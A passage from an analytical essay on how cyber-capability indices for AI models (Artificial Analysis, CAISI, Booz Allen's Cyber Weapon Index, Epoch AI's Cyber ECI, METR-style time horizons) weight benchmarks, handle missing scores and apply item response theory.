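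Equal weights for categories suit a reader who wants to know whether a model can work across different kinds of system, and they stop the largest set of tasks from dominating. However, they make the total depend heavily on small samples. There are only 23 cloud challenges, so a model that solves one more of them in all three runs gains 4.3 points in the category and 1.1 points overall. The overall gain is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models in the ranking.

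### Weights in the choice of tests

Choosing the tests also gives some skills more weight than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Cyber Index in September with three benchmarks of defensive work. All of them give the model source code, and none requires a working exploit.

| Component | What the model does | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Finds a flaw in a described area of a project and repairs it | 120 | Collinear AI |
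| DeepsecBench-AA | Finds flaws that experts have confirmed | Set of verified findings | Vercel |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Finds, reproduces and repairs memory flaws | 131 | Berkeley researchers |

All three components require the model to find flaws, two require it to repair them, and one requires it to reproduce them. Even with equal weights, a model that is poor at reproducing flaws would lose points on only one component, while a model that is poor at finding them would lose points on all three. The second model would also lose points for skills it has, since it can't repair a flaw it never found.

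Sampling also affects the weights. Artificial Analysis takes only one flaw from each of 131 projects in the CyberGym-E2E dataset, so a project with a long history of flaws counts no more than any other. The result therefore depends less on a few heavily tested projects.

Artificial Analysis describes the index as a measure of cyber defence and says that the benchmarks cover the full loop of finding, reproducing and repairing flaws. That loop doesn't include searching logs for an intruder, the defensive task on which models did worst in Simbian's tests. Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response later. Until then, the score is informative for a team that reviews its own code, but gives little information about a model's value to a team that monitors a network.

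The index also depends on firms with a commercial interest in the results. Collinear AI and Vercel supplied two of the three datasets, and IBM and Nvidia advised on scope and method. IBM sells security software, and Nvidia develops AI models as well as chips. The two company datasets are private, which makes it less likely that models were trained on the answers, but outsiders can't check whether the tasks favour a particular kind of product. The third dataset comes from academic research, and a published paper describes its full version.

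The effect of test selection is even stronger in CAIBench, from the security company Alias Robotics. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues present it as a framework whose parts contribute to a unified evaluation score. It has five categories: self-contained puzzles, contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time, cyber ranges, questions about security knowledge, and the handling of personal data. The main results table has no column for a total, and its entries are in several units. The privacy test reports precision on a scale from 0 to 1, while the contests report wins, ties and losses. GPT-5 won 40% of its contests, tied 40% and lost 20%. Its normalised score could be 0.40 if only wins count, or 0.60 if a tie counts as half a win.

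Many entries are also missing. The only model with a result in every column is alias1, which Alias Robotics developed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took two of the three puzzle sets and the cyber ranges, but none of the knowledge tests. On the three tests that both models took, Sonnet 4.5 averages 57.0% and alias1 averages 49.3%:

- Base puzzles: 75% for Sonnet 4.5 and 67% for alias1.
- Cybench: 46% and 31%.
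- Cyber ranges: 50% for both.

The result changes if each model's average includes every percentage score it has on puzzles, ranges and knowledge tests. Alias1 then comes out ahead with 59.8%, mainly because it has four scores between 72% and 89% on knowledge tests. Sonnet 4.5 has no scores on these easier tests to raise its average.

Averaging within each category first cuts alias1's lead over Sonnet 4.5 to 0.4 percentage points (55.7% against 55.3%), because the four knowledge tests then count as one category instead of four separate scores. The OECD warns that in country rankings, too, a theme with many indicators gains weight even if each indicator is weighted equally. But grouping the tests doesn't make up for missing scores. The only fair comparison uses the tests that both models took, and Sonnet 4.5 leads on those.

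An average may count the same skill twice if it includes two similar tests. When the tests' scores correlate strongly, the usual response is to drop one test or reduce its weight. The OECD cites an index of business technology in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. It cautions against relying on the correlation alone, because the two figures may still describe different things that the index is meant to cover. Likewise, a buyer might need the skills measured by each of two cyber tests even if scores on the tests rise together.

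### When one half can offset the other

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) uses the simplest rule of the four. Its Cyber Weapon Index (CWI) is the average of a Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) and a Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS). For the VRS, a model looks for flaws in two pieces of compiled software without seeing the source code. One is a small program with a planted flaw, and the other is a large real-world library with a genuine flaw. For the KCAS, the model tries to break into a defended Windows network and take full control of it, with and without a stolen login, and earns points for each stage it reaches. Booz Allen checks the result against network traffic and security logs, not the model's own account.

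In the first edition, published on 2 September, Claude Mythos had the highest CWI of the 18 models, at 80. The table compares the published scores of nine models with two alternative scores, one that counts the KCAS twice and one that uses the geometric mean.

| Model | VRS | KCAS | Published CWI | KCAS counted twice | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | 82.0 | 79.8 |
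| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | 51.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | 44.0 | 33.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | 40.3 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | 40.7 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | 34 | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | 17 | 22.7 | 0.0 |

The top three don't depend on these choices. Mythos has the highest score on both halves, so it would lead under any positive weights, and Grok-4.5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on both. The middle of the table is much less stable. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 tie at 38, but Muse Spark is second only to Mythos at intrusion and fairly weak at finding flaws, while Kimi K3 scores the same on both. Despite the tie, Muse Spark is therefore the more capable of the two for a reader who cares about intrusions. Counting the KCAS twice moves Kimi K3 down to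 seventh place, and the geometric mean moves Muse Spark down to sixth.

Eight models at the bottom of the ranking have a VRS of 0, so their order depends entirely on the KCAS, even though each half has a stated weight of 50%. The geometric mean would give all eight a score of zero and hide real differences, since their KCAS ranges from 9 to 34. An ordinary average is better for these models, unless the index is meant to identify only those that can do both kinds of work.

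The zeros are hard to explain because Booz Allen reports that models of every kind scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, which should have given them at least some points. Its description of the method doesn't state the weight of each of the two pieces of software in the VRS. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the report says all nine leading models tested through a paid interface scored zero on the genuine flaw, but then says Anthropic's leading models identified it. Without the scores for each test, a reader can't tell whether a VRS of 20 means partial success on both flaws or success on the easy one.

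The KCAS also combines how far a model gets with how often it gets there. GLM-5.2 reached the final objective in at least one attempt and scored 47. Claude Opus 4.8 got no further than obtaining credentials but scored 50, presumably because it reached the earlier stages more reliably. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) discusses a related discrepancy: the charts list five models as achieving the objective, but the text of the updated report credits only two. Sanabria thinks this means that two models do it reliably and three do it occasionally. Someone worried about an attacker who can retry many times may care more about the furthest stage reached than about the average.

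Booz Allen added the new results in an addendum that replaces some of the original rankings. According to Sanabria, GPT-6 Astra became the second model, after Mythos, to complete the intrusion reliably, less than a week after the first edition. By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 first, GPT-6.1 Sol fourth and Ember-1 fifth. The highest-ranked Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was seventh.

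Claude Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a stolen login, but the highest KCAS of any US model was 86. Full control evidently doesn't earn 100 points, so 86 may be close to the practical maximum. If so, the top models have room to pull ahead on the VRS but little on the KCAS, and the VRS would affect their ranking more than its stated weight suggests.

Booz Allen has a commercial stake in the threat that its index measures. Booz Allen (2026) announced the index in the same press release as Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by AI agents, and claimed that such countermeasures reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified this figure. The company's checks against network logs guard well against overstated results, but it chose the network, the points for each stage and the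 two halves of the index.

### Where the rankings disagree

The indices share few models under the same conditions, and close versions of a model can differ a lot, so only some comparisons are possible. Claude Opus 5 ranks first in Booz Allen's October update and is the highest-placed model from outside Google in Wiz's ranking. It also ranks first in BB Arena (2026), a single benchmark rather than a composite index, in which models try to find and exploit flaws in 100 websites and APIs. BB Arena sells similar exercises for training AI models. Opus 5 solved 22 of the 100, only one more than Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the agreement with Booz Allen about first place depends on a small margin.

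Refusals explain one of the largest disagreements. Grok 4.7 is fourth in BB Arena with 18 solved, but it refused the attack requests in Booz Allen's October test. Booz Allen marks such models with an asterisk and notes that they may still find flaws in software. If a refusal earns no points for the intrusion, the CWI can't exceed 50, however good the model is at research. The score would then reflect access rules as well as skill, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on Cybench. Gemini 3.8 also refused in Booz Allen's test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber came third in Wiz's. Flash Cyber appears from its name to be adapted for security work, so the different results may be due to the model as well as the access rules.

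Claude Sonnet 5 does much worse in Booz Allen's index than in Wiz's, mostly because the scaffolds differ. It was 15th of 18 in Booz Allen's first edition, where models had no supporting software (an added scaffold raised it to nearly the level of Mythos). In Wiz's ranking it is 31st of 57 with Claude Code, at 59.3%, but 54th with a simple loop and a single command-line tool, at 42.0%. The simple loop is much closer to Booz Allen's set-up, and under those conditions Sonnet 5 is near the bottom of both rankings.

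The results for DeepSeek's models show the effect of task choice. In Booz Allen's first edition, GPT-5.6 Sol is 29 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In BB Arena, the later DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the security firm A Security also found in November that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash caught 93% of the planted flaws in every run, more than any of the five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI.

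Under the CWI's formula, 19.5 of the 29 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash come from the VRS and 9.5 from the KCAS. So about two-thirds of the gap comes from finding flaws in compiled software, which the other two tests don't involve because they use web applications. The update from V4 to V4.1 probably also accounts for some of the reversal. A Security ran the models inside its own system of four agents, which may suit some models better than others. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on Booz Allen's compiled software and publish both halves of the score.

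## Scores inferred from a statistical model

An average can be misleading when models have taken different tests. Alias1 seemed to beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly because it had scores on easy tests that Sonnet 4.5 never took. Epoch AI and CAISI address this by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Their method, item response theory (IRT), comes from educational testing, where students may take different exams and 60% on a hard exam can be a better result than 80% on an easy one.

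### Ability, difficulty and slope

IRT gives every test-taker a latent ability, a quantity that nobody observes directly, and every question a difficulty on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 1. The formula in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

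C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is the benchmark's slope, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The expected score climbs towards 100% as ability rises above difficulty and falls towards 0% as ability drops below it, which gives an S-shaped curve.

The slope sets how sharply the score changes with ability around the 50% mark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two general benchmarks, WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

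*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, links the slope to how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a model slightly below that level fails most of them and a model slightly above it passes most of them, so the curve is steep. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, tasks of similar difficulty separate models well within a narrow range, while tasks of mixed difficulty cover a wide range but give noisier results because there are few tasks at each level.

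### How one model's scores link two tests

IRT can compare models that have never taken the same test, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists among the benefits of the approach. It needs other models whose results overlap. Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | No score |
| Y | 88% | 50% |
| Z | No score | 73% |

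If both tests have a slope of 1 and the older test has a difficulty of 0, X's score of 50% on the older test implies an ability of 0. Y's 88% on the same test implies an ability of about 2. Since Y scores 50% on the newer test, that test's difficulty must also be about 2. Z's 73% on the newer test implies an ability about 1 higher than its difficulty, or about 3. The formula then gives estimates for the missing scores, about 95% for Z on the older test and about 12% for X on the newer one.

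The comparison depends on Y's scores. If a larger token budget had raised Y's score on the newer test to 62%, the test's difficulty would be estimated at 1.5 and Z's ability at 2.5, even though Z had not changed. The example also assumes values for the slopes. To estimate those as well, an analyst needs at least two models that took both tests and got different scores, and more than two to check how well the curves fit.

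Real data have many missing scores. According to Epoch AI, an earlier edition of its general index used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, which covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. In that edition, GPT-5 scored better at its high reasoning setting than at its medium setting on both tests that the published table lists for the two, but the high setting had a slightly lower index value (149.6 against 150). Results on other tests must have lowered it.

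OpenAI changed the set-up of its capture-the-flag tests after its o3 model, so Epoch AI enters them as two benchmarks, one for o3 and earlier models and one for GPT-5 and later ones. No model appears on both, so o3 and GPT-5 can be compared only through other tests.

### Weights that nobody chose

The fit gives some scores in such an index far more weight than others, even though nobody sets the weights. Rearranging the formula gives the ability that a score p implies: C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a model scores 0.90 on a benchmark with D = 0 and a = 1, its implied ability is ln 9, or about 2.2. The same model's score of 0.60 on a second benchmark, with D = 2 and a = 2, implies an ability of 2 + ln(1.5) / 2, which is also about 2.2.

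The two results agree, but the second has much more influence on the estimate of ability. The Cyber ECI finds each model's ability by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. As ability changes, the predicted score changes at a rate of a × p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 for the first benchmark and 0.48 for the second. If the estimate of ability is off by 0.1, the first prediction is off by about 0.009 and the second by about 0.048. After squaring, the second error counts about 28 times as much, since (0.48 / 0.09)² is about 28. If the two benchmarks implied slightly different abilities, the fitted value would be close to a weighted average with 28 times as much weight on the second.

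These weights also change from model to model:

| Model's ability | Expected score on first benchmark | Expected score on second benchmark | Weights in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | First counts 50 times as much |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | Almost equal |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Second counts 28 times as much |

This is statistically reasonable, because a wide range of abilities would produce a score close to 0.90 on the first benchmark, so that score does little to narrow down the estimate. But the reasoning assumes that both benchmarks measure the same thing. If one tests exploit development and the other tests log analysis, the fit may give one skill 28 times the weight of the other just because that benchmark's tasks are closer together in difficulty and the AI model scores near the middle on it. The OECD's view that statistical weights are also value judgements applies here.

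For example, Epoch AI attributes much of Claude Mythos Preview's rise on the Cyber ECI to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, UK AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's smart-contract test, SCONE-Bench. Cybench and CyberGym could add little because the model scored close to the maximum on both. A weaker model's estimate would depend much more on those two.

The weights also depend on what the analyst assumes about noise. The squared-error fit treats a gap of 5 percentage points between predicted and actual scores as equally likely on every benchmark and at every score. *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method for Epoch AI's general index, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability. The method estimates the noise in each benchmark separately and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. In the example above, the newer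 method would cut the ratio from 28 to roughly 10 if the two benchmarks were equally noisy at a score of 50%. The Cyber ECI still uses the squared-error fit.

### Building the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI can't simply take the cyber tests out of its general index, because the 41 benchmarks that Epoch AI's *Overview* counts in it include almost none. Epoch AI builds the Cyber ECI in five steps:

1. It adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones and estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together. Before this it corrects a few scores for tasks that no model could solve. A small penalty on large values stops a perfect score from implying infinite ability.
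2. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from this joint fit and holds them fixed.
3. It estimates each model's ability again, using only the model's cyber scores.
4. It rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.
5. It repeats the estimate 2,000 times with resampled data and reports the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% interval.

The first step, the joint fit, uses a single ability to explain a model's scores in mathematics, coding and security. The difficulty of a cyber benchmark is therefore roughly the level of general ability at which models score 50% on it. A model whose Cyber ECI is higher than its general ECI does better on security tests than expected from its other results. This comparison is useful, but the method assumes a common scale for cyber and general ability and can't show that a separate cyber ability exists.

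The resampling in the last step is called a bootstrap. Epoch AI starts with 200 alternative sets of difficulties and slopes. For each set, it draws ten random samples from a model's cyber scores with replacement, so a score can appear more than once or not at all. If the estimate changes a lot from sample to sample, the interval is wide. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a domain. If a model had only two scores, about half of the samples would contain just one of them.

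The interval covers uncertainty about the benchmarks' parameters and about which of the existing tests a model took, but it can't account for skills that no benchmark tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because the scale fixes their values, so the other intervals describe positions relative to those two models.

### Fifteen benchmarks or thirty-four

In June 2026 Epoch AI described the index as a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, and its current documentation refers to 34. The apparent growth is probably a matter of counting. The June list has fifteen entries, and several of them contain separate tests:

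| Entry in the June list | Separate tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 15 |
| UK AISI's capture-the-flag suite (four levels) | 4 |
| UK AISI's cyber ranges | 2 |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests (old and new set-up) | 2 |
| Eleven other benchmarks | 11 |
| Total | 34 |

If this count is right, the set of tests hasn't changed, and OpenAI's ranges make up 44% of the components. An OpenAI model tested on all the ranges has 15 scores from a single suite, while other developers' models probably have none, because the results come from OpenAI's system cards. Results within one suite are likely to be correlated, but the bootstrap draws them as if they were independent, which would make the intervals for OpenAI's models too narrow.

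Epoch AI had a similar choice with ExploitBench. It prepared the data so that each of the 41 flaws could enter the index as a separate component, but then decided to keep ExploitBench as one component. Splitting it would have added 40 more components about a single JavaScript engine. This choice has much the same effect as setting a weight.

CTI-REALM is still the only defensive test in the list. The stronger version of Mythos Preview has no CTI-REALM score in the June data, so its index value includes no direct evidence about defence.

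In June, that version of Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5. The newest published comparison is Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, from October. It ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, first among open-weight models.

### What the rescaling hides

Step 4 converts a model's raw ability, C, into an index value of 130 + 20 × (C − S) / (G − S), where S is the raw ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and G is that of GPT-5. Epoch AI applies the same rule to its indices for mathematics and software engineering. Each of these indices therefore rises by exactly 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, however fast models improved in that domain.

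Suppose that raw ability doubled its pace in cyber:

| | General ability (raw) | Cyber ability (raw) | General index | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 150 | 150 |
| Later model | 3 | 6 | 160 | 160 |

The two indices are identical even though cyber ability rose twice as fast, so a reader who compared their long-run trends would wrongly conclude that cyber ability had only kept pace. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against using its domain indices to compare long-term progress.

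A single jump in cyber ability still shows up in the Cyber ECI. If the later model had a raw cyber ability of 8 instead of 6, its Cyber ECI would be 170 while its general index stayed at 160. The extra 10 points would show that its cyber ability was higher than the pace between the two reference models would predict. For the same reason, the Cyber ECI can show whether progress in cyber has sped up or slowed down.

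Scores also depend on the choice of reference models. If GPT-5's raw cyber ability had been 5 instead of 4, the later model in the table would have a Cyber ECI of 154 instead of 160. A reference model that is unusually weak in one domain makes every later model look stronger there.

### CAISI's method: one task at a time

CAISI (2026) described its method in May, in an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method applies IRT to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, which is closer to how examiners use IRT. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − D))), where D is now the difficulty of that task. This formula omits the slope, so it treats every task as separating models equally sharply. CAISI chose this version, the simplest form of IRT, partly because it predicted results well.

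CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher should solve it 91% of the time. The same advantage raises a 10% chance to 53% and a 90% chance to 99%. The May evaluation describes 200 points as tripling the odds, which is the same scale after rounding.

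In that evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 across five domains, including cyber. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. To interpret an ECI value, however, a reader has to put it back into the formula with a particular benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Leaving out the slope also means that, if all models attempt the same equally weighted tasks, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many it solves. Solving a hard task and failing an easy one gives the same estimate as the reverse. CAISI sets the weights explicitly: each benchmark counts equally within its domain, and each domain counts equally in the total. Under this rule, if CAISI combined ExploitBench (41 tasks) with its own capture-the-flag benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 tasks), one ExploitBench task would count about as much as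 seven capture-the-flag tasks.

| | Cyber ECI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| What the model explains | Scores on whole benchmarks | Success or failure on single tasks |
| Slope | Estimated for each benchmark | The same for every task |
| Weights | A by-product of the fit | Equal for benchmarks and domains |
| Source of results | Published by others | Mainly CAISI's own tests |
| Unit | 20 points between two reference models | 400 points for tenfold odds |

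The task-level method needs a record of every attempt, so CAISI has to run most tests itself. This takes more work, but it lets CAISI give all models the same scaffold and token budget. Epoch AI can use totals read off a chart, so it can cover many more tests, but those totals come from tests run under different conditions.

Task-level IRT is also harder to apply to AI because testers have few models and a great many tasks, whereas school examiners usually have thousands of students and a few dozen questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of fitting IRT models in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. The traditional methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't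 follow a bell curve. CAISI's May estimate used 35 models, which is few by the standards of educational testing. Its simple version of IRT has fewer parameters to estimate than other versions, so it is probably more reliable with so few models, but it could still be affected.

### Kimi K3 and missing scores

A fitted statistical model can also estimate scores that a tester hasn't measured. The May evaluation lists a score of 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with a note that CAISI inferred it from a subset of the tasks. Such an estimate is reasonable if the subset is typical, but it isn't additional evidence about the AI model.

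The estimate for Kimi K3, which rests on ExploitBench alone, went much further. CAISI and UK AISI ran only some of their cyber tests on the model because of how it was hosted.

The most visible effect of having few tasks is a wider interval. As a rough guide, if ExploitBench consisted of 41 equally difficult pass-or-fail tasks and Kimi K3's score of 32% were the share it passed, the 95% interval would extend about 114 points in each direction on CAISI's scale, enough to roughly double or halve the odds of passing a task. With 285 such tasks, it would extend only about 43 points. The real calculation is more complicated because ExploitBench gives partial credit, but more tasks would still narrow the interval.

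More ExploitBench tasks would make the interval narrower, but the estimate would still rest on exploit development in one JavaScript engine. If Kimi K3 were unusually good at web attacks or unusually poor at breaking into networks, its overall score wouldn't reflect that. The interval doesn't include this risk, because the statistical model assumes that a single ability explains the scores on every benchmark.

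The two institutes also had a result from the cyber range The Last Ones, which wasn't part of the estimate but supports the ranking. Kimi K3 beat the earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 on both tests, scoring 32% against 24% on ExploitBench and averaging 17 steps against 11 on the range. The most capable models beat Kimi K3 on both, but the size of their lead is less clear. On ExploitBench, they achieved arbitrary code execution, the top tier, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On the range, Kimi K3 got about 60% as far as they did.

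OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. From that score alone, CAISI could have estimated a minimum for the model's ability but not a maximum.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

Kimi K3's scores were missing for a practical reason unrelated to how well it would have done, so their absence makes the estimate less certain but does not bias it. If a developer leaves out results because they are poor, the estimate will be too high.

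IRT gives some protection against selective reporting. A developer gains little by publishing only easy tests, because IRT accounts for their difficulty and a high score on them implies only moderate ability. But it can't correct for a developer that picks the tests on which its model did unexpectedly well. Suppose a company runs six equally informative tests, and each gives an estimate of ability with a random error of about 5 index points. The average of all six would typically be off by about 2 points. If the company publishes only the three tests with the highest estimates, the combined estimate will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A bootstrap can't detect this bias, because it resamples only the published scores.

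CAISI found a large difference of this kind for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On the suite CAISI had committed to in advance, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of benchmarks may not explain the whole difference, because CAISI's suite also includes private tests, on which a model can't benefit from having seen the answers in training.

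Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only their best scores. To limit the effect on its general index, it runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which report good and bad results alike. The cyber data have less of this protection because Epoch AI ran none of the fifteen benchmarks in its June list, and 18 of the 34 separate tests rely on OpenAI's system cards. However, OpenAI reports many of the same tests for successive models, which makes a missing result easier to notice. UK AISI, the research group Lyptus Research and several academic teams supplied independent scores.

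Outside tests support Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, presents it as the state of the art on CyberGym and says that it more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai chose those tests, but CAISI ran its own assessment in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the model.

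Training a model to do well on well-known benchmarks has a similar effect to selective reporting. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so its general index may understate how far these models are behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. That finding is about general capability, but if the same is true in cyber, Barry's figure of 6–7 months for the gap is too low.

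### When one number doesn't fit

Ho and colleagues state that their method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a single number can capture an AI model's capabilities. The gaps between predicted and actual scores show a pattern, which they would not if the assumption were true. A related analysis by Epoch AI found a second dimension in general benchmarks, which it called "Claudiness" and which roughly means being good at code and weak at other things.

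Similar differences appear in cyber tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capabilities level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but its overall capabilities level with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. A separate cyber score therefore adds information that a general score lacks. Results also vary between kinds of cyber test. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks in UK AISI's tests, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a cyber range. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

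An index built from narrow tasks would therefore rate both open-weight models higher than an index built from ranges would. UK AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. It also can't tell whether the models lacked security skills or lost track of a long plan. Either weakness would matter to someone worried about attacks on whole networks.

A model's inferred score also depends on which other models and tests are included in the fit. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes this objection to IRT and factor analysis in general, and adds that the quantities they produce are hard to interpret. Epoch AI acknowledges that new data can slightly change a model's score even when that model has no new benchmark results. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's own version of the index combines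 internal and external benchmarks. Scores from the two versions can be compared only if the versions share enough tests and use the same reference models.

The spacing of the scale depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Epoch AI suggests that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Without that assumption, someone could stretch the upper end of the scale, change the curves of the harder benchmarks to match, and predict exactly the same scores. It is hard to see why puzzles, cyber ranges and detection rules should all follow the same curve.

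An alternative is to estimate several abilities for each model, as *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does for general benchmarks. In four of its ten runs, the fit converged on a second solution, which shifted its forecasts of when AI will surpass groups of human experts by anywhere from a few months to years. A Cyber ECI with separate abilities for discovery, exploitation and defence would have much less data. With only one defensive test, it would fall short of Epoch AI's minimum of two benchmarks for a defence score.

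## Human working time and expert ratings as a common scale

A Cyber ECI of 160 means little unless you know that the scale puts GPT-5 at 150. Testers can also make different tests comparable by basing each task's difficulty on human judgment or working time instead of models' scores. They can use the time an expert needs for the task or experts' ratings of its difficulty. A puzzle, a web attack and a flaw in a large program can then go on the same scale, even if no model has tried them yet.

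### From task lengths to a horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon (the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because there was no intuitive way to compare different benchmarks. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, but the procedure works for any set of tasks that a program can mark:

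1. Time experts on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the experts generally get the same instructions as the AI agents.
2. Run the model on all the tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of human time.
3. Read off the length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

The curve has the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

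Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A stronger model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

Suppose that t is in minutes, α is 4 and β is 0.8. The chance of success is 50% when log₂(t) = 4 / 0.8 = 5, so the 50% horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (4 − 1.39) / 0.8, or about 10 minutes. This model would complete 18% of two-hour tasks. Two models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons. If α were 8 and β were 1.6, the 50% horizon would again be 32 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be about 18 minutes.

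The horizon does not measure how long the model works. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours, and the model may finish them in minutes.

### Three sets of cyber tasks

Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's procedure to attack skills. It was a hobby project by a software engineer, and it combined five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time | Source of the times |
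|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Peters's estimates, with some tasks timed by hand |
| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYU CTF Bench | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First team to solve the task in competition |

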